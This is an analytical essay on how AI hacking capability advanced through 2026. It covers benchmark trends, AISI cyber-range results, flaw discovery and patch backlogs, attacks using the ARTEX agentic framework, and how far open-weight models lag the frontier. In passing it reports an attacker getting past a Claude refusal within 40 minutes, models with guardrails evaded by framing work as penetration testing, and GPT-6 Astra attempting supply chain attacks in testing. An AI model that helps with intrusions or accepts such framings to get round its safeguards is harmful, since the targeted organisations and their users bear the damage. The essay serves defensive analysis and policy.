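*How good is Mythos?* supports his general point. Anthropic's chart includes only its own models, so it can't show whether the frontier had moved. The post applied the public ECI method to Anthropic's published benchmark scores and estimated a score of 160.4, about one month ahead of the trend across all companies. With a selection of benchmarks that the post's author considered better, the estimate rose to 161.5, or two months ahead, with a range of 0.3 to 4.5 months.

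Even this may be slightly too high. The post dated Mythos Preview from Anthropic's announcement, but dated other models from when they became generally available. Its higher estimate also depends a lot on SWE-bench Pro, a software benchmark whose answers Mythos Preview may have partly memorised.

Anthropic's jump could be real even if Naam's objection is right, because a company can move much faster than usual while it catches up to a frontier that keeps its old pace. On Anthropic's scale, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the company's previous trend, or about five months ahead. Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was only one point above the trend, but it is probably a smaller model, so its score doesn't clearly show whether the faster pace continued.

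Later frontier models are more informative. Epoch AI's September trend line, extended back to 7 April, gives a score of just under 160. Mythos Preview would then be less than two months ahead of the trend even on the higher estimate, though Epoch AI has re-estimated the scale since then.

If the record had kept rising by 67 points a year from Mythos Preview's 161, it would have passed 200 by November, but it reached only 174. That rules out a lasting fourfold speed-up, but not a smaller one. The 13-point rise took seven months, a rate of about 22 points a year, compared with the usual 14. This probably overstates the lasting rate, because the calculation ends with Fable 5.2, which is itself unusually far above the trend line.

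### Hacking tests after Mythos Preview

For hacking, later models make an isolated break from the trend look less likely. The security company Irregular runs CyScenarioBench, which tests whether models can complete attacks from start to finish. Epoch AI checked with Irregular that the scores different AI companies report are comparable.

| Model | CyScenarioBench score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% |
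| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 29.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% |

If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend in April, a model on the old trend should have matched it in about November. GPT-6 Astra came out in September and scored twice as high as Mythos Preview. This suggests that the best models' hacking ability stayed above the old trend until at least September, although we can't tell by how much from one benchmark.

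Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra also got a perfect score on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the public flaws in training, so it built a private version with 20 more recent ones. GPT-6 Astra still ran its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. During the test, it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. These results are for a special-access version that ordinary users don't get by default.

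AISI announced a more dramatic result on 1 December. After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI built harder ranges. The hardest is Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models solved the range in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

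*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 12 such runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released about ten weeks later. AISI had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to last much longer.

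The models tested hypotheses about the network and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen on its earlier ranges. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the network's design, told organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress changed their risks.

Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the test had important limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI responded to the attack. Some Windows protections were off, and the software lacked recent security updates. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations use. AISI had also intended the models to break into the outer systems before reaching the protected ones, but a configuration mistake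 let them skip that step.

The Zero Energy results also can't show how far the models were above a trend. AISI reported results for only three models, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero doesn't show whether it nearly succeeded or barely started.

Irregular's graded tests suggest a large but less stark difference between the same two generations. In its FrontierCyber suite, models attack real software and hardware without planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite.

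## What happened to cyber attacks and defences in 2026

A jump in hacking ability can lead people to find more flaws, patch more of them, and observe more attacks. In 2026 these increases came at different times. Discoveries of flaws rose sharply in April, patches had reached record levels by September, and observed attacks rose noticeably only in the autumn. Different models also seem to have driven the increases. Expensive frontier models did much of the searching for flaws, while cheap open-weight models were behind most of the attacks that investigators could examine.

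### The search by defenders

In June, Epoch AI collected accounts from companies that had searched their own software with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, thought the model was as good as an elite human researcher, though the model found no new types of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks got the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) in under three weeks, but it credited this to frontier models in general, including OpenAI's. Palo Alto Networks and the internet company Cloudflare noticed that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide which minor flaws to fix.

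Epoch AI then counted the publicly recorded high- or critical-severity flaws at 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected the count to keep growing because flaws take time to reach the public records.

The rise coincided with the arrival of Mythos Preview, but it also coincided with a lot of new money. Anthropic's credits were worth up to $100 million, and an OpenAI programme called Daybreak added more. The two explanations fit together like this:

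flaws found = spending × flaws found per dollar

If spending stayed level, May's figure means searchers found 3.6 times as many flaws per dollar as before. If spending doubled, they found 1.8 times as many per dollar, and if it rose 3.6-fold, the new model was no better value than the old methods. The spending figures are needed to tell which of these happened. Searchers tend to find the easy flaws first, so doubling spending should less than double the number of flaws found. Higher spending is therefore less likely to explain the whole rise, though it could still explain much of it.

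The cleanest test would be to give an older model the same budget and the same code. The closest case is curl, where Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw after other AI tools had searched the code. If those tools had also searched other software first, the spike in April and May might have been much smaller. But curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, so it probably had fewer flaws left to find than most of the code Glasswing partners were searching.

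Better checking could also have raised the count by reducing false alarms. A maintainer with time to check ten reports a week would confirm two flaws if eight of the reports were false alarms, but eight flaws if only two were. The number of confirmed flaws would quadruple even though the tool sent no more reports. Cloudflare remarked on how few false alarms Mythos Preview raised, and Epoch AI thinks the saving in human effort may be enough to make a practical difference.

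### Patches and warnings

Finding a flaw creates work for everyone who uses the software. That spring, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*.

On 17 June, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, forecast that by 2028 hackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale (Computer Weekly, *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*, 2026). Five days later, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date "in months, not years" (Computer Weekly, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*,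 2026).

On 27 August the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed an open letter about a "limited window" for strengthening defences. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* reported more than 100 signatories.

By 22 September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In early November, Horne pointed out that large technology companies were now fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts still hadn't seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

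The British government was also using frontier AI to find flaws in its own networks. It had planned a four-week trial called Project DROMOS, then extended it to live systems, where the trial found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical.

A patch doesn't protect a system until someone installs it, and the number of patches issued doesn't show how many people have. Suppose an IT department receives 100 urgent patches a month and can install 120. If the number it receives then rises in step with Epoch AI's count, it receives 242 in April and 362 in May, leaving 364 waiting at the end of May. Even if the flow dropped back to 100 a month, clearing the backlog would take another year and a half. So a burst of discoveries by defenders can leave some organisations exposed for much longer than the burst lasts.

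Attackers were already exploiting slow patching. The NCSC's annual review found that even government-linked groups often got in through flaws that already had patches. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a spring 2026 analysis from a Washington think tank, noted that attackers now start scanning for a new flaw within minutes of its publication.

The annual review also gives a rough baseline for attacks. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks from September 2025 to August 2026, or about 153 a month. It helped with 337 of them and classed 80 as nationally significant, according to The Next Web's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026). Most successful attacks used familiar methods. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began with phishing, misuse of a valid account, or exploitation of a public-facing application or remote service.

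That review year ended just before the attacks started to change.

### The autumn attacks

In July 2026 a developer released ARTEX, a free program for testing an organisation's security, on the code-sharing site GitHub. It has no AI model of its own, so the user connects one and states a goal in ordinary language. Several AI agents then scan the target, look for a way in and extract data. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert of 13 November, reports that malicious hackers began using ARTEX in August or earlier.

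In some of these intrusions, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting a system. In South Korea, attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. The FBI also described an attack on customers of a backup service, ConnectWise Cloud Backup, that gave the attackers access to more than 2,250 connected accounts. But the version of the alert from six days later, in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), mentions only attempted sign-ins to those accounts, so the attackers may have got into far fewer.

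The developer removed ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, but other people already had copies. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) reports that 8,427 ARTEX control panels were visible on the internet from June to late November, and that 7,596 of them first appeared after the removal. Some of those belong to researchers and legitimate security testers, so the figure is better evidence that the tool spread than of how many criminals use it.

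The best-known victim was the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, which detected an attack on 22 October. POLITICO reported that the EU's own security team had identified ARTEX. The attack disrupted payroll, medical reimbursements and other staff services for more than ten days, according to *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026). Investigators found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand. The Commission's response may have caused some of the disruption, since it took several applications offline as a precaution, according to *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack* (Cameron, 2026). *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that this was the first time the EU had reported an attack using an AI tool.

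On 24 November an NCSC blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving ARTEX and similar programs, which the NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks. The post named five others, including PentAGI and RedAmon. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold inside a network.

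On 5 December the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to the whole class of tools. The Next Web's *FBI warns hackers are using AI agents against government and infrastructure* (2026) reports that the campaigns had been running since at least October and had targeted government, law enforcement and critical infrastructure worldwide. The FBI did not name any victims or say how many incidents there had been. ThreatRoundup adds that CISA, the US cyber defence agency, had responded to incidents at federal, state and local bodies, and that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

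The FBI's first alert came out during a run of large American outages, which hit Microsoft 365, air traffic and several banks. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence connecting the outages to the tool.

### Whether the total number of attacks rose

The reports from the UK look inconsistent. In September and on 3 November, they showed no rise in attacks to match the rise in flaws, but on 24 November they showed a marked rise in attacks since September.

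Delay could explain part of this. Victims take time to notice an intrusion, report it and work out what the attacker used, so a rise that began in September might not have been clear to the NCSC until November. The statements may also be about different things, because the earlier ones compared attacks with the large number of newly found flaws, and the autumn attacks mostly didn't use those flaws.

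Another possibility is that attackers changed their tools without attacking much more often. Suppose there were 100 attacks a month and five used AI. If 30 now use AI and 75 don't, AI-assisted attacks have risen sixfold while the total has risen 5%. Both "a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks" and "no comparable rise in attacks" would then be accurate.

The number of recorded attacks also depends on how easy they are to detect. The frameworks generate a lot of conspicuous network traffic, which sometimes contains the word "artex", so defenders who know what to look for can identify these attacks easily. A careful criminal who asked a chatbot for help with each step would be much harder to spot. Some of the rise could therefore come from investigators learning to recognise the tool. However, The Next Web reports that attackers may replace "artex" with something like "security-scan", which would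 hide some attacks from the count.

The FBI and NCSC warnings, together with confirmed victims in several sectors, make it very likely that AI-assisted attacks increased. How abruptly they increased is much less certain, because without monthly counts nobody can distinguish a sudden jump in September from a steady climb that people began to notice then. For flaw discovery, Epoch AI had a baseline and could compare each month with it.

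### Cheap models and old weaknesses

ARTEX can use Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models, but investigators who examined copies under attackers' control found mostly Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI attributes this to the models' balance of ability and low cost, and to their lack of visible guardrails when the user described the work as penetration testing. The NCSC similarly blames the combination of the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as quoted in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

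The attackers could manage with cheaper models because the targets were easy. According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses were new, and the tools the agents ran gave attackers no new abilities. The FBI lists supplier portals, old services and staff applications among the systems that ARTEX is good at getting into, because organisations protect them less carefully than their main products. The AI adds persistence, since an agent can try every forgotten login page at hundreds of organisations, learn from each failure and carry on overnight, at a cost low enough to make even minor targets worthwhile.

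Stronger models don't necessarily behave differently when a simple method works. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. Martin reported in September that in most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

The autumn attackers therefore mostly exploited weaknesses that Project Glasswing wasn't trying to fix. Its partners were fixing unknown flaws in important software, which doesn't stop anyone from logging in with a stolen password. So the attacks don't show that Glasswing failed. We also can't conclude that it worked because there was no disaster, since nobody knows how many of those flaws criminals would have found and used if the partners hadn't fixed them.

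The evidence about which models attackers use also has gaps. Investigators probably see more of the careless attackers than of the careful ones, who may prefer better models. Some attackers could also be getting frontier models from illegal resellers, although the FBI's findings suggest this is less common.

CSIS anticipated much of this in the spring. It argued that fears of AI inventing new kinds of attack were distracting people from the more ordinary problem of AI making existing attacks faster and cheaper. The NCSC's findings support that. But CSIS also called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational", and within about half a year the FBI was warning about tools that automate every step from the first scan to data theft.

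CSIS also expected moderately skilled groups to gain the most, because beginners often can't recognise the mistakes in AI-written code. The FBI now says that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations. Such a framework may have removed the obstacle CSIS identified, since the agent can test its own code and rewrite it when it fails, even if the user doesn't understand why.

None of this shows what criminals would have done with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from them. Some sceptics point out that no catastrophe followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5, which scored about as well on many hacking tests, and this is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. But GPT-5.5 was weaker at writing exploits, and criminals had had little time to build anything around the model when Epoch AI discussed the argument in June.

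### How far the attacks trailed the capability

The delay between capability and effect depends on which capability one starts from.

| Starting point | Date | Time until September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic discloses that an AI agent did most of the work in a spying campaign | November 2025 | 10 months |
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 5 months |
| A developer releases ARTEX | July 2026 | 2 months |

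The attackers were mostly using other models, so the five months between Mythos Preview and the attacks are probably the wrong interval to measure. The best open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking by about six months in the autumn, and a low-cost family like DeepSeek Flash was presumably further behind. Before April, therefore, frontier models probably already had the ability these attacks needed.

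The spying campaign is better evidence of when that ability first appeared. CSIS describes it as one of the first confirmed cases of its kind, and probably the work of a group backed by the Chinese state. From 2025 into 2026, one person used Claude Code and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies, while still directing every stage. Claude refused to help, but the person had a live attack running 40 minutes later. Capable attackers could therefore already do this with commercial models, and the change in 2026 was that many more people could.

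Of Narayanan and Kapoor's three stages, turning the models into a convenient product seems to have taken most of the time. Once ARTEX existed, malicious hackers adopted it within weeks, which fits the earlier argument that criminals face few of the delays that slow hospitals and banks. Something similar might have happened without ARTEX, though, because models were also getting cheaper and better over the same months and other frameworks were available.

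The forecasts were reasonably accurate on timing. In June the Five Eyes agencies said "months", and the rise that the NCSC later described began within about three months. Horne's forecast for 2028 now looks cautious, since hackers were already using AI against known weaknesses in the autumn of 2026, though "at scale" is so vague that whether the forecast has come true is arguable. It is too early to judge the NCSC's November forecasts. The agency considers it highly likely that by 2028 attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure, and that China and Russia will routinely use AI in their cyber operations. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts faster, larger and more efficient operations in pursuit of largely the same goals.

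To predict any of these dates from a capability curve, a forecaster would also have needed to know that old, neglected systems were the relevant target, how capable a cheap model had to be to attack them, and when someone would publish a tool that made such attacks easy.

Attacks that need frontier-level skill may be still to come. In December the NCSC estimated that open-weight models will probably match the models that solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, some time in 2027. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC Says AI Has Taken a Step Change in Offensive Cyber Capability* (2026), this estimate rests on AISI's report that open models trail the frontier by four to six months. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so a four-month lag would end in January. The NCSC says that good basic security would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen so far. However, both Astra models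 got into Zero Energy even though it followed many of the recommended practices.

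## What absolute and relative capability mean

The NCSC's forecast for 2027 combines claims about absolute and relative capability. Absolute capability is what a model can do, such as break into a network like Zero Energy. The claim that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months is about relative capability, because it compares models with each other. A single release can change that gap, but it doesn't change what existing models can do.

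### Absolute capability

Absolute capability is what a model can do on a fixed task, or how much harm of a fixed kind it can cause, whatever other models can do. An exact claim has this form:

probability that the model completes task T under conditions E ≥ q

The conditions E include the model's tools, its token limit and whether its safeguards are on. The threshold q is the success rate at which the model counts as able to do the task.

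The Last Ones is AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners received completed it in six of ten attempts. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later ran the same test on Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts. Whether a model counts as able to complete the attack depends on q, the required success rate. If q is 50%, Mythos Preview probably has the ability and Kimi K3 almost certainly doesn't, but if q is 5%, both probably have it.

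A level of harm is harder to hold fixed than a task because it also depends on the target. A model that can shut down a typical hospital's network may lose that ability if hospitals install their security updates, even though the model hasn't changed. A cyber range avoids this by keeping the target the same, but it becomes a worse guide to real networks as they change.

### Five baselines for relative capability

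Relative capability is how a model compares with a baseline, so a claim about it is incomplete unless the baseline is stated. The five most common baselines in arguments about AI are the developer's previous model, the best rival model, the best freely available model, human experts, and defenders. The conclusion about Mythos Preview's relative capability is different for almost every one of these baselines.

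It was far ahead of Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6. On the ExploitGym benchmark, for instance, it wrote about ten times as many working exploits.

Assessments of Mythos Preview's lead over its best rival changed twice between April and June, first because a new rival appeared and then because AISI tested a stronger version of Mythos Preview. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, no other model had completed The Last Ones. By the end of the month, GPT-5.5 had completed it almost as often as the early version of Mythos Preview and had outscored that version on a range of small hacking puzzles. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. After AISI tested the stronger version, Epoch AI considered Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits by June.

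The best freely available models were far behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the same spring, matched Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on short hacking tasks. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than the even older Sonnet 4.5.

Mythos Preview was roughly as good as human experts at finding flaws, if Mozilla's comparison with an elite researcher is right. Human ability barely changes from year to year, so a claim about capability relative to humans is almost an absolute one. The comparison still depends on which humans are chosen and how much time they get.

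The tests don't measure capability relative to defenders, because nobody was defending the simulated networks. Outside the tests, relative capability depended on the defender. Mythos Preview found almost nothing new in the heavily audited curl, but Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, for Anthropic, 2026). Those partners were using the model themselves, so it strengthened defenders as well as threatening them.

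Someone could therefore cite evidence that Mythos Preview is a huge leap, that it is about level with its rival, or that it is no better than a good human researcher. A rule that restricts models "far ahead of the baseline" would have applied to it on 7 April under the first three baselines, but might have stopped applying three weeks later if the baseline was the best rival.

### The access effect and the performance effect

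Absolute abilities can spread to everyone while the relative order stays the same. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this by looking at what a given training budget buys:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The function f_h converts dollars into computing operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The function f_a converts operations into performance and improves as researchers find better algorithms. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

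These improvements have two effects. The access effect is that a fixed level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys more performance, so those who could already afford the old level move to a higher one.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three actors: a large investor in computing, a secondary actor such as a smaller company, and an individual. All three want "Capability X", which a model gains once its performance passes a certain level. At first nobody can afford it. The large investor gets it first, followed by the secondary actor and finally the individual.

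To see what happens to the gap, suppose the budgets are $1 billion, $10 million and $100,000, and the cost of training a model with Capability X starts at $10 billion and falls tenfold a year.

| Year | Cost of Capability X | Who can afford it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | Nobody |
| 1 | $1 billion | The large investor |
| 3 | $10 million | The smaller company as well |
| 5 | $100,000 | Everyone |

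In year 5, the large investor can still spend 10,000 times as much as the individual. Ho and colleagues estimate that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of ability, which would put the investor's model about 1.5 units ahead, or roughly one and a half times the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The lead was the same size in year 0, when nobody had Capability X, so someone who tracked only the lead would have missed the whole process.

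In practice, a lead can grow or shrink. The gap widens because large investors have raised their spending much faster than others and keep some of their better algorithms secret. It narrows when performance nears a ceiling, as with programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and left a richer developer almost nothing to gain. And if a large investor publishes its model's weights, the individual gets Capability X immediately instead of in year 5.

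Pilz and colleagues also point out that a company with the best model can use its lead to look for vulnerabilities before people with weaker models can exploit them. Anthropic tried to do this three years later with Project Glasswing. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this works everywhere, because even a very good model of proteins might not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a slightly worse one.

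### Meek and mighty metrics

Whether the gap between rich and poor developers closes can also depend on the metric. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares frontier models with "meek" models, whose developers keep the same training budget every year. Meek models still improve, because everyone benefits from better chips and algorithms. Frontier models improve faster because their developers also keep raising their budgets.

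Let P(C) be the score that a model reaches with effective training compute C, which counts better algorithms as extra compute. The frontier's compute grows by a factor of b each year and the meek model's by a smaller factor, a. Both start at C₀. The metric is meek if, for every such pair of growth rates above 1, the gap eventually vanishes:

P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t → ∞

Otherwise the metric is mighty, meaning that some gap persists. It may grow for ever or settle at a constant.

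Any metric with an upper limit, such as a benchmark scored out of 100%, is meek if it rises smoothly with compute and never falls. This is because both models' compute grows without end, so their scores approach the same limit and the difference between them shrinks to zero.

A metric with no upper limit can be meek too, but only if it grows extremely slowly. The boundary is log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Squaring the compute, say from 10²⁴ operations to 10⁴⁸, adds just 0.69 to it. If P(C) grows more slowly than this, so that P(C) / log log C tends to zero, the gap closes. (The theorem also requires that the metric's growth, plotted against log log C, eventually stops switching between speeding up and slowing down.)

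The logarithms of the two amounts of compute are t log b + log C₀ and t log a + log C₀. The difference between them keeps growing, but their ratio approaches log b / log a. Taking logarithms again turns that ratio into a difference, which approaches the constant log(log b / log a). The boundary is therefore at log log C, where the gap neither closes nor keeps growing. Ho and colleagues' ability scale is mighty because it rises with log C, which grows much faster than log log C, so the gap on it keeps growing.

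Suppose that a frontier model gets 99% of answers right and a meek model gets 98%. The gap is only one point, but the meek model makes twice as many mistakes. On the earlier 32-step task, the meek model would succeed 52% of the time and the frontier model 72%. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute, so closing this one-point gap could be very expensive.

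The table applies that estimate to two models that each start with a 10% error rate. It uses the paper's growth rates: each year, chips deliver 1.36 times as much computing per dollar, algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient, and the frontier developer triples its spending.

| Year | Frontier error rate | Meek error rate | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates | Meek model's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
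| 2 | 4.72% | 6.62% | 1.90 | 1.4 | 0.9 years |
| 5 | 1.53% | 3.57% | 2.04 | 2.3 | 2.3 years |
| 10 | 0.23% | 1.27% | 1.04 | 5.4 | 4.5 years |
| 20 | 0.005% | 0.162% | 0.16 | 30 | 9 years |

By year 20 the two models have almost the same score, but the meek model makes 30 times as many mistakes as the other and is nine years behind it.

Whether absolute or relative capability matters more depends on what people want from the model. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One checks the AI's code every few hours and wants each piece to be right. Accuracy can't go above 100%, so the cheaper model will eventually be good enough. The other wants the AI to work alone for as long as possible, which has no obvious limit, so the frontier model keeps its advantage. Similarly, a better chess engine can go on beating other engines, but a cheap smartphone already beats any human.

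The choice of metric can therefore reverse the policy conclusion. If the bounded metric is right, very many developers will eventually have the ability. Rules that bind a few companies won't contain it, and restricting a rival country's access to chips will only delay that country. If the unbounded metric is right, a few rich companies or governments will stay ahead. Chip controls can then preserve a gap, and the concentration of power becomes the bigger worry.

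Hacking seems to involve both kinds of metric, those with a ceiling and those without. Helping someone reproduce a known vulnerability is a fixed task, and once a model does it reliably, a better one adds little. The number of targets an attacker can hit has no such ceiling. Adapting to a defender who is also using AI depends on the abilities of both attacker and defender, so neither kind of metric describes it well. Nor does either kind cover a winner-take-all contest, where the best model could win every time by a tiny margin.

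The theorem does not establish how soon a gap will close. In the table, the gap grows for more than three years before it starts to shrink, and a law may need to work during those years.

The distinction also matters less for absolute capability than it first seems. Even on a mighty metric, the meek model eventually reaches every level the frontier has reached, as long as chips and algorithms keep improving for everyone. At the growth rates above, it takes about 1.8 times as long, so a level the frontier reaches in year 5 becomes available on a fixed budget in year 9, whether or not the gap is closing.

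### A constant lag

Open-weight developers haven't fallen further and further behind in the way the table's last column suggests, presumably because they don't keep to fixed budgets. A constant delay describes them better. If open-weight models always trail by L months, then

open-weight ability now = frontier ability L months ago

Suppose the lag L between frontier and open-weight models is six months and the frontier rises by 14 ECI points a year. Open-weight models then stay seven points behind, so the relative gap never changes. But each new absolute capability still becomes available to everyone six months after it reaches the frontier. If frontier models can first do something dangerous in January, then in July anyone can download a model that can do it too.

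The same lag in time can also mean a larger gap in capability. If the frontier's pace doubled to 28 points a year, open-weight models would be 14 points behind, but each ability would still take just as long to reach them.

In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. It gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the longer cyber ranges, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI put less weight on the ranges because there were fewer of them. It also thought its set-up slightly underestimated the open models.

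Other estimates of the lag are similar but depend on the ability measured. CAISI (2026) also found GLM-5.2 close to Opus 4.6 at hacking, but its general ability was closer to GPT-5.2's, which was six months older. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a general lag of four to eight months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, at six to seven months on Epoch AI's hacking index.

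AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months means that open-weight models can complete tasks 36% to 55% as long as those frontier models can. Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one full-length attempt at a cyber range cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6, compared with $46 and $1.19 with the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

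### Whether open models have reached Mythos Preview's level

AISI warned in July that it couldn't tell from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Epoch AI estimates that the old trend wouldn't have reached Mythos Preview's level until November, so open-weight models four to seven months behind that trend would reach it between March and June 2027.

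As of July, Kimi K3 had succeeded once on The Last Ones, which showed that it could attack a small, weakly defended network. On average, though, it reached step 17 of 32, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, which uses flaws in Chrome, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 never ran its own code, while the best models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

In late September, Fasano and colleagues announced that models as capable as Mythos Preview had arrived, citing GLM-5.3, which could build complete exploits without human help. But "as capable" may be a little strong, since *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the same results as nearing Mythos Preview. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in how dangerous GLM-5.3 looks.

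Two other measurements suggest that GLM-5.3 fell short. CAISI published an assessment of it on 17 September, so it was out by then, and Barry's lag of six to seven months puts it level with the frontier of mid-March at the latest, before Mythos Preview. Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open model, but still behind the leading models.

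The best evidence that an open model has caught up came on 8 December. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's newest model, with Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, on three new cyber ranges. Martin (2026) gives the scores in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. On a small corporate network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close but did not succeed. Each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42.

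Epoch AI considers Mythos 5 modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. If Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Mythos 5, an open-weight model has probably reached the April level, at least for attacks on simulated networks. Moonshot published the weights in November, seven months after Anthropic's announcement and well before the old trend would have predicted. But ten attempts per range is a small sample. The April jump was clearest in writing browser exploits, and these ranges don't show whether Kimi can do that as well as Mythos Preview.

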